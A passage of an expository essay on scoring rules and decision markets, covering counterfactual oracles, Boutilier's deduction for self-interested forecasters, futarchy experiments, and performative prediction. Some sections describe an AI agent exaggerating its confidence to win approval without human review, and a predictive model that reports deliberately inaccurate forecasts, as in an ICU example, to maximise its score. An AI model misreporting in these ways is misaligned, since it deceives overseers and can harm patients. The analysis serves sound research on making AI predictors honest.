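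Their experiment shows a different drawback. A small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only the erased cases. When people read a prediction, actual profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network predicts 6 and the company earns 7.8. The only prediction that would come true after publication is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, where the formula implies that the typical error settles at about 4.4 when average unread profit is 12.5.

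Whether this is a fault depends on the question. An investor wants to know what the company will actually earn, but someone asking about floods wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the warning, and hopes that publishing the forecast will keep it from coming true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about forecasts of future risks.

Erasures must also be hard to predict. If the company erases only answers to unimportant questions, the oracle has no incentive to be honest about the important ones. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the remedy for machine learning, which is to choose the scored cases at random after the system has answered. If the system can't predict which cases will be scored, the scored questions can't differ noticeably from the rest. But the world can still respond differently to scored and unscored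 answers, as it did in the experiment.

Other people's oracles can undo this protection. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a 2019 forum post, imagines several groups that each build an oracle to predict the same market. When one group erases its oracle's answer, traders still read the other groups' answers. Each oracle therefore learns from market outcomes that the other oracles have influenced, unless all the groups use the same random draw to decide when to erase. If ten oracles each had 1% of their answers erased independently, all ten answers would be erased on about one question in 10²⁰.

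Some designs avoid hiding answers from real users. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* confines erasures to the model that the system uses for planning, so the quality of the answer depends on how well that model represents a world without the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on a fixed dataset, whose labels exist before the predictions, so that the consequences of a published prediction never affect the training of the system that made it. But a dataset of past decisions may contain little about a kind of plant that nobody has built, and the paper leaves open whether the data would be enough to recognise a particular danger.

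## Forecasters who care which action is taken

A meteorologist can't change the weather, but may still care what people do about it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster about the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a rented banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would like the mayor to rent the hall.

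Suppose a wet ceremony in the park would cost the town $10,000 and the hall costs $5,000, so the mayor rents the hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 50%. The mayor pays the forecaster by the quadratic score, and the forecaster also gains the equivalent of 0.1 points of score if the mayor rents the hall. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 30% earns 0.58 on average by reporting honestly, and the mayor chooses the park. Reporting 50% earns an average score of only 0.50, but the gain from the hall rental raises the total to 0.60. With this stake, a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is between about 28% and 50% does best by reporting 50%.

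This forecaster lies only because of the stake in the hall. Unlike the adviser on solar and wind, the forecaster can't gain by steering the choice towards a more predictable result, because the forecast is about rain whichever venue the mayor picks, and everyone will see whether it rains.

### Subtracting the stake

Write r for the report, a(r) for the action the mayor takes after reading it, and b(a, ω) for the forecaster's benefit from action a when the weather is ω. The forecaster ends up with

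payment(r, ω) + b(a(r), ω).

Boutilier calls this total the net score. The mayor can make it equal to any strictly proper score S by paying

S(r, ω) − b(a(r), ω).

The benefit then cancels, and honesty is the best strategy for the usual reason. In the example, the mayor deducts 0.1 whenever the town rents the hall. The forecaster who believes 30% still expects 0.58 from honesty, but now only 0.50 from exaggerating.

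Boutilier also proves that no other form of payment makes honesty optimal. The forecaster responds to the total of payment and benefit. If honesty maximizes that total for every belief, the total is itself a proper score, so the payment must be that score minus the benefit.

The mayor doesn't have to reveal in advance what chance of rain would lead to a booking. The mayor only needs to announce the score and promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the town's decision, as long as the forecaster can check that decision afterwards. Keeping the cutoff secret without deducting the gain would weaken the incentive to lie but not remove it.

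The same subtraction works for the energy company. Under the p² score, an adviser who gives solar a 0.5 chance and wind a 0.25 chance expects to score 0.25 by reporting honestly and 0.0625 by steering the company to wind. If the adviser has a friend in the wind business and values a wind farm at 0.2, steering is worth 0.2625, which is more than honesty. Deducting 0.2 from the score whenever the company builds wind brings the value of steering back to 0.0625.

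### Getting the forecaster to take part

A large deduction may make the forecaster unwilling to take part. Suppose the booking is worth 0.7 to the forecaster. A forecaster who thinks rain is 50% likely expects a score of 0.5 and a deduction of 0.7, which means paying the mayor 0.2. One who thinks rain is 30% likely would expect to earn 0.58 by reporting honestly, but may prefer to say nothing and hope that the mayor rents the hall anyway. Adding 0.2 to every payment solves both problems, because the expected quadratic score from an honest report is never below 0.5, so the total is never below 0.7.

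Some proper rules secure participation whatever the forecaster expects the mayor to do without advice. The cheapest of these only compensates the forecaster for what they give up. Here it pays 0.7 if the ceremony is in the park and nothing if it is in the hall. The forecaster ends up with 0.7 whatever they report, so they have no incentive to lie or to be accurate. The mayor can encourage accuracy by adding a small quadratic score.

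The compensation a forecaster needs depends on how far their interests conflict with the town's. Someone who wants the hall rented in exactly the cases where the mayor should rent it needs none. Boutilier recommends choosing forecasters whose interests match the decision maker's or whose stakes are small, and suggests that employees often have matching interests and outside consultants often have small stakes. An employer can also require a forecast.

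### A stake that the mayor can only estimate

Suppose the mayor knows only that the booking is worth between 0.05 and 0.15 to the forecaster, and deducts 0.10. If the true value is 0.15, the forecaster still gains 0.05 from the booking, which is enough to reward exaggerating any belief between 34% and 50%. Without the deduction, exaggerating would pay off for beliefs as low as 23%. If the true value is 0.05, the deduction is too large, and a forecaster who believes anything from 50% to 66% reports slightly less than 50% to avoid it.

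Boutilier proves that if the mayor knows each benefit to within a range of width δ, and always takes the estimate from the same point in the range, lying gains the forecaster at most δ. The harm to the town is also limited, because the lies that change the decision occur near the cutoff, where the mayor is almost indifferent. In the example, a forecaster with the 0.15 stake can cost the town up to about $1,600 in expectation after the deduction, compared with $2,700 without it. Quadrupling the score would halve the range of beliefs that the forecaster misreports, but raise the fees. The penalty for misreporting needs to be steep only near 50%.

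Asking the forecaster what the booking is worth to them doesn't help, since they can avoid a deduction by answering "nothing". Boutilier mentions preliminary work with Sandholm suggesting that a decision maker who always takes the best action can't, in general, get honest reports of both the forecast and the stake.

### Forecasters who can change the outcome

Some forecasters can influence the event they forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give two examples. A market on terrorist attacks might reward terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch might reward sabotage.

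An engineer who gives a launch an 80% chance of success expects a score of 0.68 from an honest report under the quadratic score. The engineer would get 1 by making the launch fail and forecasting failure. The asymmetric p² score removes this motive because it gives 0.64 on average for the honest report and 0 for a correctly predicted failure.

Protecting a market costs more. Under the quadratic score, a trader who cuts the forecast from 80% to 60% gains 0.56 if the launch fails and loses 0.24 if it succeeds. A bonus built into the score cancels out in a market, so the company would have to give every such trader a separate bonus of at least 0.8 for success. Shi and colleagues prove that, with n participants, any scheme that never rewards harmful actions must in the worst case cost the company on the order of n times as much as one that sometimes does.

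Boutilier finds a similar cost in markets where traders care about the decision. A trader who values booking the hall at 0.7 won't correct a forecast that is about to lead to that booking unless the correction earns at least 0.7. A subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of traders seems unavoidable.

Competition between forecasters doesn't remove the danger. A reader commenting on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a forum post about Hudson's zero-sum method, imagines a forecaster who bribes the leading candidate to drop out and then bets on the opponent. The person who replied accepts the point but notes that a purely predictive model can, by default, only predict.

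### Reports that win approval

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a decision maker who can't deduct anything from the forecaster's pay because somebody else has fixed the score. The decision maker can choose only how to respond to the report. The paper's main application is an AI agent that reports its confidence in a plan and may get permission to carry it out without human review.

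Boutilier's example of a division head who forecasts demand for a new product has the same structure. Suppose a launch would earn the company $4 million if demand is strong and lose $6 million if it is weak. The company should launch if the probability of strong demand is at least 60%, the break-even point. The score is minus the squared error, so a head who believes this probability is p but reports r lowers their expected score by (p − r)². Approval of the launch is worth 0.04 to the head in the same units. If the company doesn't launch, it still scores the forecast, using rivals' sales to tell whether demand was strong.

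If the company approves the launch whenever the head reports 60% or more, a head who believes 55% can get approval by reporting 60%, which lowers their expected score by only 0.0025. Any head who believes between 40% and 60% gains by reporting 60%, but at 40% the company expects to lose $2 million on the launch.

The heads still misreport under a gradual rule, such as one that approves each product with a probability equal to the report. Every head whose belief p is no higher than 98% then adds two percentage points, because the report r that maximizes 0.04r − (r − p)² is p + 0.02. The company can work out the true beliefs by subtracting two points, but under this rule it launches the 55% product 57% of the time and rejects the 70% product 28% of the time.

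For a small exaggeration h, the cost is h², while the gain is roughly 0.04 × h × the slope of the approval rule. If the slope is positive, the gain is larger when h is small enough. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, under any smooth, strictly proper score, everyone reports honestly only if the chance of approval is the same for every report. Such a rule ignores the forecasts. The most profitable rule has to separate products above 60% from those below, and therefore gives some heads a reason to exaggerate. (Boutilier had suggested that a gradual random rule could make honesty optimal if the score were steep enough. With a smooth score, steepness makes the exaggeration smaller but doesn't eliminate it.)

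### Raising the bar

The company can allow for the exaggeration by approving only reports of at least 80%. A head who believes exactly 60% would lose (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 by claiming 80%, which is what approval is worth. The loss is larger for a head with a lower belief and smaller for one with a higher belief.

| Belief | Cost of claiming 60% | Approved with a bar of 60%? | Cost of claiming 80% | Approved with a bar of 80%? |
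|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0225 | Yes | 0.1225 | No |
| 55% | 0.0025 | Yes | 0.0625 | No |
| 70% | Not needed | Yes | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 85% | Not needed | Yes | Not needed | Yes |

The head who believes 55% reports honestly and accepts rejection, while the head who believes 70% claims 80% and comes out 0.03 ahead. The company therefore launches the same products as it would if it knew the heads' true beliefs, except for a tie at exactly 60%.

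In general, the bar is the report at which someone whose true probability is the break-even probability would lose as much expected score by misreporting as the value of approval. For the squared error, that is the break-even probability plus the square root of the value of approval. Doubling the weight on the score would lower the bar to about 74%, and using the logarithmic score instead would put it at about 73%. Lovén and Tarkoma call the bar the reserve. It doesn't depend on how many good and bad products the heads propose, unlike the reserve price in a standard auction model, which depends on the distribution of bidders' values.

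The company can also replace the sudden cutoff with a chance of approval that rises in a straight line from zero at a report of 70% to certainty at 80%. Each head then makes the same report as before, except possibly one who believes exactly 60%. If the rise is shallower, some heads with beliefs just above 60% report less than 80%. The company loses very little if the slope is only slightly too shallow, because the loss shrinks with the cube of the shortfall in slope as the slope approaches the required one.

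The company loses information about the products it approves. Every forecaster whose belief is between 60% and 80% reports 80%, so the company can't tell a marginal product from a fairly promising one. That doesn't matter if the company uses the report only to decide whether to launch, but it would matter if the factory also used the report to plan production. Lovén and Tarkoma give the similar example of a doctor who reads a triage score that was also used to make a decision.

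### When approval is worth too much

No report can exceed 100%, which limits how high the company can set the bar. A head at the 60% break-even point gives up at most (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 by exaggerating. A bar can therefore perfectly separate the heads above break-even from those below it only if approval is worth no more than 0.16.

If approval is worth 0.25, any head whose probability is above 50% will claim certainty to get it. The company can respond by approving claims of certainty 64% of the time and rejecting all other claims. This lowers the expected value of claiming certainty to 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, so only heads whose probability is at least 60% find it worthwhile. The company then rejects every bad product, but also 36% of the good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the company can't do better without approving some products below the break-even point. They leave open whether it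 could do better by approving some of them.

The logarithmic score always allows a workable bar, because falsely claiming certainty risks an infinite penalty. If approval were worth 0.25, the bar would be about 88%.

### Knowing what the forecaster wants

If the company could charge a head 0.04 for each approval, a method known as Boutilier's deduction, it could keep the bar at 60% and get honest reports. When a higher bar would also work, the charge makes the reports honest but doesn't improve the choice of products. When approval is worth more than 0.16 under the squared-error score, no bar can sort the heads perfectly, but the charge still does.

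To calculate the deduction, the decision maker must know how much the forecaster benefits from each action, and from each outcome if the benefit depends on it. To set the higher bar, the company must know how much approval is worth to the forecaster relative to the score. Suppose the company wrongly estimates this value at 0.04.

| True value of approval | Lowest belief approved with a bar of 80% | Lowest belief approved with a charge of 0.04 and a bar of 60% |
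|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70% | 77% |
| 0.04 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.0625 | 55% | 45% |

The higher bar is less sensitive to the mistake. With the charge, a head near 60% can cross the bar with a small lie that carries almost no expected penalty, so even a small error in the charge affects many decisions. With the bar at 80%, the same head already has to tell a large lie, and each further point of exaggeration adds substantially to the expected penalty. For the squared-error score, the higher bar is less sensitive to any mistaken estimate, provided that both methods can work.

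However, the higher bar relies on people exaggerating when it benefits them. A head who believes 70% and reports 70% gets approval under the charge but not under the higher bar. A single bar also can't work for everyone if some heads want approval much more than others. The company would have to estimate each head's stake and set a separate bar for each.

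## What conditional prices mean and what experiments found

A company can misread the prices in a decision market even if every trader is honest, because a decision often reflects what the decision maker knows. If a company usually launches products when it has good news, a launch is a sign of good news, and traders will take that into account when they bet on how the launch would turn out.

### What a launch reveals

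Suppose a product launch succeeds with probability 0.8 when demand is high and 0.2 when demand is low, and the two are equally likely. The board knows from private research which it is, and launches only when demand is high. Traders haven't seen the research, but they know how the board behaves. Since they get refunds unless the launch happens, their bets count only when demand is high. An honest trader will pay 80 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the launch succeeds. If the board launched regardless of its research, the launch would succeed with probability 0.5.

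The price accurately forecasts how the board's launches turn out. In causal inference notation, P(success | launch) is 0.8 but P(success | do(launch)) is 0.5, where "do" means that someone makes the launch happen regardless of demand.

The gap can also reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the board can instead update its old product, which succeeds 60% of the time whatever the demand. The market prices the launch at 80 cents and the update at 60. A new chief executive who trusts these prices and launches every year would succeed 50% of the time. Updating every year would succeed 60% of the time, and the board's old practice of choosing based on its research succeeded 70% of the time.

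In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a similar reversal for a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. The board knows exactly what the shares would be worth either way, while traders know only the range of possible values. The conditional prices favour keeping the chief executive, even though dismissal is the better choice given what the traders know. Hanson designed this example as a worst case and plotted others to show that the problem is rare overall.

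A decision maker's hidden motives can have the same effect as private research. In the June 2025 blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines traders who think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but who have also heard rumours that the chair of the board wants to destroy him. If she fires him, the rumours are probably true, and she may go on to damage Tesla to wipe out his wealth. The share price conditional on firing Musk is therefore low, even though firing him would itself raise the share price.

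Election prices need the same care. Marginal Revolution estimates from movements in ordinary market prices that Platner was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. The post notes that this assumes the news mainly changed his chance of dropping out, not the party's prospects in other ways. Conditional contracts would make that inference unnecessary. But if Platner were most likely to drop out after a scandal that also hurt his party, the contract prices would still combine the effects of the scandal and of replacing him.

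### If the company follows the prices

The company could promise to act on the market's final prices alone, so that the board's private research no longer affects the choice. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy". Dynomight argues that even with this promise, conditional prices can differ from the causal effects of the choice, and gives an example with two coins.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Traders can buy a contract on either coin that pays $1 if the coin is flipped and lands heads. When the market closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice for anyone who has to pick now. But somebody may find out which way coin B lands before the market closes. If it always lands heads, its price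 will rise, the organiser will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund. A trader may therefore pay more for a contract on B than for one on A.

Bolton Bailey tried this on Manifold, a website where users create prediction markets. Traders first bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted. Bailey then revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close, and by the close the prices reflected what each coin would do. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* presents the test as part of a long argument about futarchy.

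In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the earlier prices were badly biased. He attributes the bias to traders setting a price before new information arrives, and somebody then using that information to make the decision. If the organiser always flips the better coin after the announcement, nobody can lose money on B, so a contract on it is worth up to $1. If the organiser flips the wrong coin 5% of the time, the contract is worth about 96 cents. A company that waits for the final prices isn't misled by the earlier ones.

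Dynomight then proposed a version in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day the organiser draws a whole number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market immediately, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The announcement therefore has a 50% chance of coming before the close. If B is in the lead until then, a contract on it is worth

(0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5) = 0.74.

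The top line is the chance that the organiser flips B and it lands heads, with and without an announcement. The bottom line is the chance that the organiser flips B at all. If the market closes without an announcement, the organiser flips a coin with a 59% chance of heads instead of one with a 60% chance.

That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but B would still have a higher price than any coin A with a chance of heads below 74%. The organiser could therefore lose up to 15 points by following the prices, so Hanson's word "minor" doesn't fit every case.

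Hanson agrees that acting on such prices would be a mistake. He proposes opening a new market just before each possible decision, where the options are to flip A, flip B or wait. If the organiser waits, bets on flipping B today are void, so tomorrow's news can't make them more valuable. A contract on flipping B today is then worth 59 cents. This works if the company controls when it decides, but less well if an emergency or a court ruling might force a decision at any moment.

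### What the critics have and haven't shown

A commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the bias disappears when a trader's own bid would decide the result. Suppose a market will flip any coin priced above 50 cents, and a trader accidentally raises the price of a 40% coin to 51 cents. The trader should sell, because the accidental bid is no evidence that somebody discovered good news about the coin.

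The argument is sound for that trader, who would rather have a refund than a bad bet. But other traders have no reason to push the price back below 50 cents, just as nobody would correct Othman and Sandholm's false price. The argument also doesn't refute the version with the random close, where B's high price depends on news that may still arrive.

Dynomight also proved that if a contract gives refunds whenever the final price is below some cutoff, no formula for the other payments can make traders always bid their overall beliefs. The proof resembles the argument about Ann and Ben. Two traders who disagree only about what would have happened if the market had not gone ahead expect the same payment from every bid.

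Another commenter objected that a company needs to know only which choice is right, not everybody's overall beliefs. The theorem doesn't show that the market chooses badly, but the coin example with a random close does, though only under particular assumptions about timing and information.

Much of the dispute concerns how easily a company can avoid Hanson's three-step sequence. Hanson discussed the problem in a 1999 talk and in papers published in 2006. Dynomight made the argument in 2022, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, as the earliest fully general statement of the problem they know of. When Dynomight asked Hanson whether he thought market prices converge to P(A | do(B)), he replied that traders and decision makers should use the same kind of conditional probability. He didn't say yes, and he took no position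 on which kind they should use.

Hanson recommends announcing the moment of decision clearly and letting people with inside information trade. In the launch example, insiders would solve the problem if they moved the price to 80 cents when demand was high and 20 cents when it was low. But a market with refunds pays insiders nothing for bad news that stops the launch, so they need another reason to reveal it, such as owning shares in the company.

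### Why a random choice closes the gap

If the board tosses a coin and launches on heads, traders learn nothing about demand from the launch. An honest trader then pays 50 cents for the contract, which matches the true 50% chance that an unconditional launch will succeed.

A company doesn't have to decide everything this way. Hanson suggests rolling two dice and letting a coin decide only if both show a one. The company follows its own judgement on the other 35 rolls out of 36. Traders bet on what happens if both dice show a one and the company then launches. The price is again 50 cents, but the bets are void 71 times out of 72, so traders have little reason to spend money on research.

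Adding some randomness to the board's usual practice isn't enough by itself. Suppose the board launches with probability 0.9 when demand is high and 0.1 when it is low. With refunds, the price is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Now suppose the company gives no refunds but divides each payment by the probability it used when it made the choice. A contract on success is worth

0.5 × 0.9 × (0.8 / 0.9) + 0.5 × 0.1 × (0.2 / 0.1) = 0.50.

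The weights that remove a trader's reason to influence the decision therefore also remove the information that the decision carries. This requires the board to divide each payment by the probability of a launch given its research, which is 0.9 when the research is favourable and 0.1 when it isn't. If it divides every payment by the overall chance of a launch, 0.5, the price is still 74 cents.

In his post on selection bias, Hanson proposes that the company randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, which avoids having to adopt changes that look bad. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates for accepted changes could still be biased. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on a random rejection.

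In the launch example, suppose that without a launch, the old product succeeds with probability 0.7 when demand is high and 0.3 when it is low. If the board launches only when demand is high, a bet on success that counts only if there is no launch is worth 30 cents. Randomly rejecting some launches raises this only to 32 cents, because demand is still low in most years without a launch. But a bet that counts only after a random rejection is worth 70 cents. The bet on success with a launch is worth 80 cents, so launching adds ten percentage points to the chance of success in years when the board wants to launch. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of launching in other years.

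### People trading alone and in pairs

Theory shows that a trader can gain by lying in a market with refunds, but not how often people will do so. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested this in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, using participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants traded in two markets, each about an urn with 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. They knew what was in both urns. A computer acted as the decision maker, with the goal of drawing a black ball. The researchers used a logarithmic market maker and varied the starting prices.

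Each person traded alone for eight rounds under one of four decision rules. The researchers made manipulation as easy as they could. They excluded nearly half of the candidates for failing a test on the rules, and the trading screen showed the expected payment from each market. In rounds where lying was more profitable, it earned about five times as much as honesty on average. Participants earned about $2.50 for a session of about 15 minutes.

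| How the computer chose an urn | Participants | Rounds in which the worse urn had the higher price | Rounds in which the rule chose the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both | 67 | 17.4% | Not applicable |
| At random, ignoring prices | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| At random, favouring the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always took the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

People manipulated prices when they could profit from it. In those rounds, the combined error in the two prices was about 6 cents larger under the last two rules than when the computer drew from both urns, compared with a baseline of about 33 cents. The estimates imply that, halfway through the session, the worse urn had the higher price in about 27% of these rounds under the deterministic rule, compared with 19% when the computer drew from both.

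These effects are small given how much people could gain by lying. Teschner and colleagues suggest that most traders habitually push prices towards what they believe. The researchers admit that even they felt tempted not to manipulate during the training runs.

The comparison between the last two rows isn't a fair test of the theory of random decisions. The random rule paid according to the colour of the drawn ball and voided the other market, but Teschner and colleagues don't describe dividing the payments by the probability of the choice. Without that division, a trader may still gain by steering the decision. The rule was also very random, with an error rate about what would result from following the higher price only two-thirds of the time.

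Even a better random rule might have done little for a decision maker who wanted only the best choice, and not accurate prices for both urns. If correct weighting had brought the share of misleading prices back down to 17.4%, a random rule would have chosen the better urn more often than the deterministic rule only if it picked the lower-priced urn less than about 7% of the time.

In the second experiment, people traded in pairs with a time limit, 94 of them under the deterministic rule and 92 under the random rule that ignored prices. When traders could profit from lying, the errors under the two rules were almost the same, and Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation. This fits the theory that other traders can undo many lies, but the estimate is imprecise. The difference was 0.6 cents with a standard error of 5 cents, so the true increase could still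 be as large as the 6 cents found in the first experiment.

### A laboratory market with incomplete information

The participants on Mechanical Turk each knew what was in both urns, so they had nothing to learn from one another. In *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, a doctoral thesis at Massey University, ElKashef (2023) gave people only part of the information. Ninety-six people took part in twelve sessions at the University of Auckland. In each round of the main experiment, four of them traded on two urns. A red urn held eight red balls and two blue ones, and a blue urn held the reverse. Two of the traders each saw one ball from the first urn, and the other two each saw one ball from the second.

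Each group of 32 people played eight rounds under one of three rules:

- The experimenter revealed both urns, so the participants were trading in two ordinary prediction markets.
- The experimenter revealed only the urn that the prices rated more likely to be red.
- The experimenter revealed that urn with probability 75% and the other with probability 25%, and divided the payments by these probabilities.

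The average price error was about 5 percentage points larger under the deterministic rule than in the prediction markets. Under the weighted random rule, it was less than 3 points larger, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The difference between the two decision markets wasn't significant overall either.

The clearest differences came when both balls from an urn were blue. The chance that the urn was red was then 6%.

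| Rule | Average price of red | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Both urns revealed | 19% | 13 points |
| Weighted random choice | 29% | 23 points |
| Urn with the higher red price revealed | 36% | 31 points |

In this case, the error under the deterministic rule was significantly larger than under the weighted random rule. ElKashef suggests that people with blue balls may have followed others who were buying red. The payment scheme may be a simpler explanation. The deterministic market gave no refunds, so contracts on the urn that was not revealed became worthless. Buying blue contracts on an urn lowered its red price, which made the experimenter less likely to reveal that urn and the contracts less likely to pay. People with evidence for blue therefore had little reason to buy it. Under the random rule, a winning blue contract on the urn less likely to be revealed paid $4, which made up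 for the lower chance of revealing it.

The weighted rule still gave less accurate prices than the prediction markets in this case, though a risk-neutral trader would have had the same incentives under both. One possible reason is that people dislike holding contracts that usually pay nothing. When the two balls from an urn had different colours, the weighted market's average error was about 5 points smaller than that of the prediction markets.

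ElKashef treats the 384 urn markets as independent observations, although they come from 96 people who each played eight rounds, so the statistics probably overstate how certain the differences are. ElKashef describes an earlier laboratory study, Forsell's 2016 doctoral thesis, in which prediction markets again did better than both kinds of decision market. Forsell found no significant difference between decision markets with and without proper incentives.

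The experimental evidence that a deterministic decision makes prices less accurate is stronger than the evidence that weighting corrects them. The experiments also involved small stakes and gave participants little time to learn. A professional trader with millions of dollars at risk would have a much stronger reason to look for ways to profit by lying.

### Programs with more time to learn

Wang and Pfeiffer's simulated traders had many thousands of rounds to learn, and some learned to lie under the max rule. The main test of a random rule used 3, 5, 9 or 15 traders, each of which saw one ball. The decision maker took the better-looking urn with probability 90% and divided the payments by the probability it had given to the urn it chose.

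The final forecasts soon came close to those of a statistical model that saw all the balls. The programs together did about as well as a single program that received all the balls. As the number of balls grew, the single program needed more rounds to reach a given accuracy, but the team did not. Each program in the team only had to learn to combine one new ball with the previous forecast.

The decision maker got fewer red urns than it would have by always choosing the better-looking urn, because it deliberately chose the other urn 10% of the time. The simulation supports the theory where its assumptions hold, because the programs learn from average payments and face the same kind of problem repeatedly. A person who trades for eight rounds can't average out the rare, large payments the way the programs can.

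### Letting markets decide proposals

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* states that futarchy has been little used in practice, though Hanson has recently reported a sharp rise in interest and activity. Much of the activity is in cryptocurrency organisations, whose members own tradable tokens. In the usual design, people trade the token in a pass market and a fail market for each proposal, and the proposal passes if the pass price is higher. MetaDAO, the best-known example, began deciding proposals this way in 2023, using prices averaged over several days.

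This rule is deterministic, and traders may have a large stake in the result. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes hypothetical attacks in which a proposer raises the pass price above the fail price without creating a matching benefit for token holders. The post concludes that a secure version of futarchy can't be fully open and automatic, because some of the defences need human reviewers.

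A market may not stop a bad proposal. Suppose an organisation has a million tokens worth $10 each, and somebody proposes that it pay them $100,000 for useless work. If the proposal passes, each token will be worth $9.90. To get it passed, the proposer has to hold the pass price just above $10 by buying from everyone who wants to sell. Buying 500,000 tokens would cost the proposer $50,000 in overpayment, half of the $100,000 they would receive. If the proposal failed, they would get their money back. The main obstacle is that they would need $5 million to buy the tokens.

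The organisation can make this harder by requiring a margin. If the pass price has to be 3% above the fail price, the proposer overpays by 40 cents for each token, and the attack loses money once the proposer has to buy more than 250,000 tokens. But the organisation will also reject proposals that would raise the token's value by less than 3%.

The timing of the decision involves a similar compromise. Teschner and colleagues report that traders on the American Civics Exchange, a political prediction market, manipulated prices just before a monthly deadline that determined their prizes. The exchange responded by closing at a random, unannounced time on the final day. A random close makes it harder to trade last, but in a decision market it would also mean that nobody knows whether news will arrive before the close, as in Dynomight's second coin example. Averaging prices over several days also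 makes a last-minute trade less effective, but the average includes prices that traders set before the latest news, when they still expected refunds if the news was bad. Hanson recommends measuring prices over a short, announced period and paying more for information just before it begins.

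## What this says about an AI predictor whose reports select actions

A developer can replace the traders with an AI model and their payments with a score used in training. If a hospital treats patients according to the model's forecasts, different forecasts lead to different treatments, even though the model only makes predictions. This complicates some researchers' hope that such a model, called an oracle, would be safer than an AI system that acts. Whether the model is in effect choosing the treatment depends on what its training rewards and whether training produces a system that pursues that reward.

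### When a forecast changes its own outcome

The forecast that could set off a bank run is an example of performative prediction, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later research, traces the word "performative" to the philosophical term "performative utterance", a statement that does something by being made, such as a promise. In one of the survey's examples, a family buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. Developers then face a loop in which they train a model, people react to it, and those reactions change the data.

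In Hudson's example, an intensive-care unit gives extra care to any patient whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast can be right about these patients. A forecast of 90% gets them the extra care, so 20% die, while a forecast of 20% leaves them without it, so 90% die.

| Forecast chance of dying | Extra care? | Actual chance of dying | Expected quadratic score |
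|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | −0.16 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.74 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | −0.30 |

The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the closest value to 90% that doesn't trigger the extra care. It is 20 points too low and leads to the highest death rate.

A model that simply learns from results behaves differently. If the hospital refits it to each new batch of patients, its forecast jumps between 20% and 90%, and 55% of patients die on average. If training instead moves the forecast a little towards each result, Hudson notes that it hovers around 70% without settling. The forecast can stay around 70% only if about 70% of patients die. That is still bad, but better than the 90% death rate that a score-maximizer would cause by staying at the threshold.

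### Why the best-scoring report is usually inaccurate

The hospital's threshold is an extreme case, because a change of one point in the forecast can alter a patient's chance of dying by 70 points. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a predictor also gains by reporting inaccurately when its forecast has much less influence on the outcome. As with the division heads who exaggerated to win approval, the penalty for a small error is very small and is outweighed by the gain, which here comes from a more predictable outcome.

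Let f(p) be the chance of an event after a forecast of p, and G the honest score. If the best report is neither 0 nor 100%, and the functions are smooth, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

The left side is the error in the report, which is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the honest score is flat there. For the quadratic score, the right side is f′(p) × (p − 0.5), so an influential forecast is accurate only at 50%.

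Suppose a forecast of 80% would be exactly right, and each extra point in the forecast raises the real chance by a fifth of a point. The best report is then 90%, which raises the real chance to 82%. Its expected score is 0.692, compared with 0.680 for the accurate forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the world's response to the forecast is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never both accurate and less than certain. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already shown that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation when there are two outcomes.

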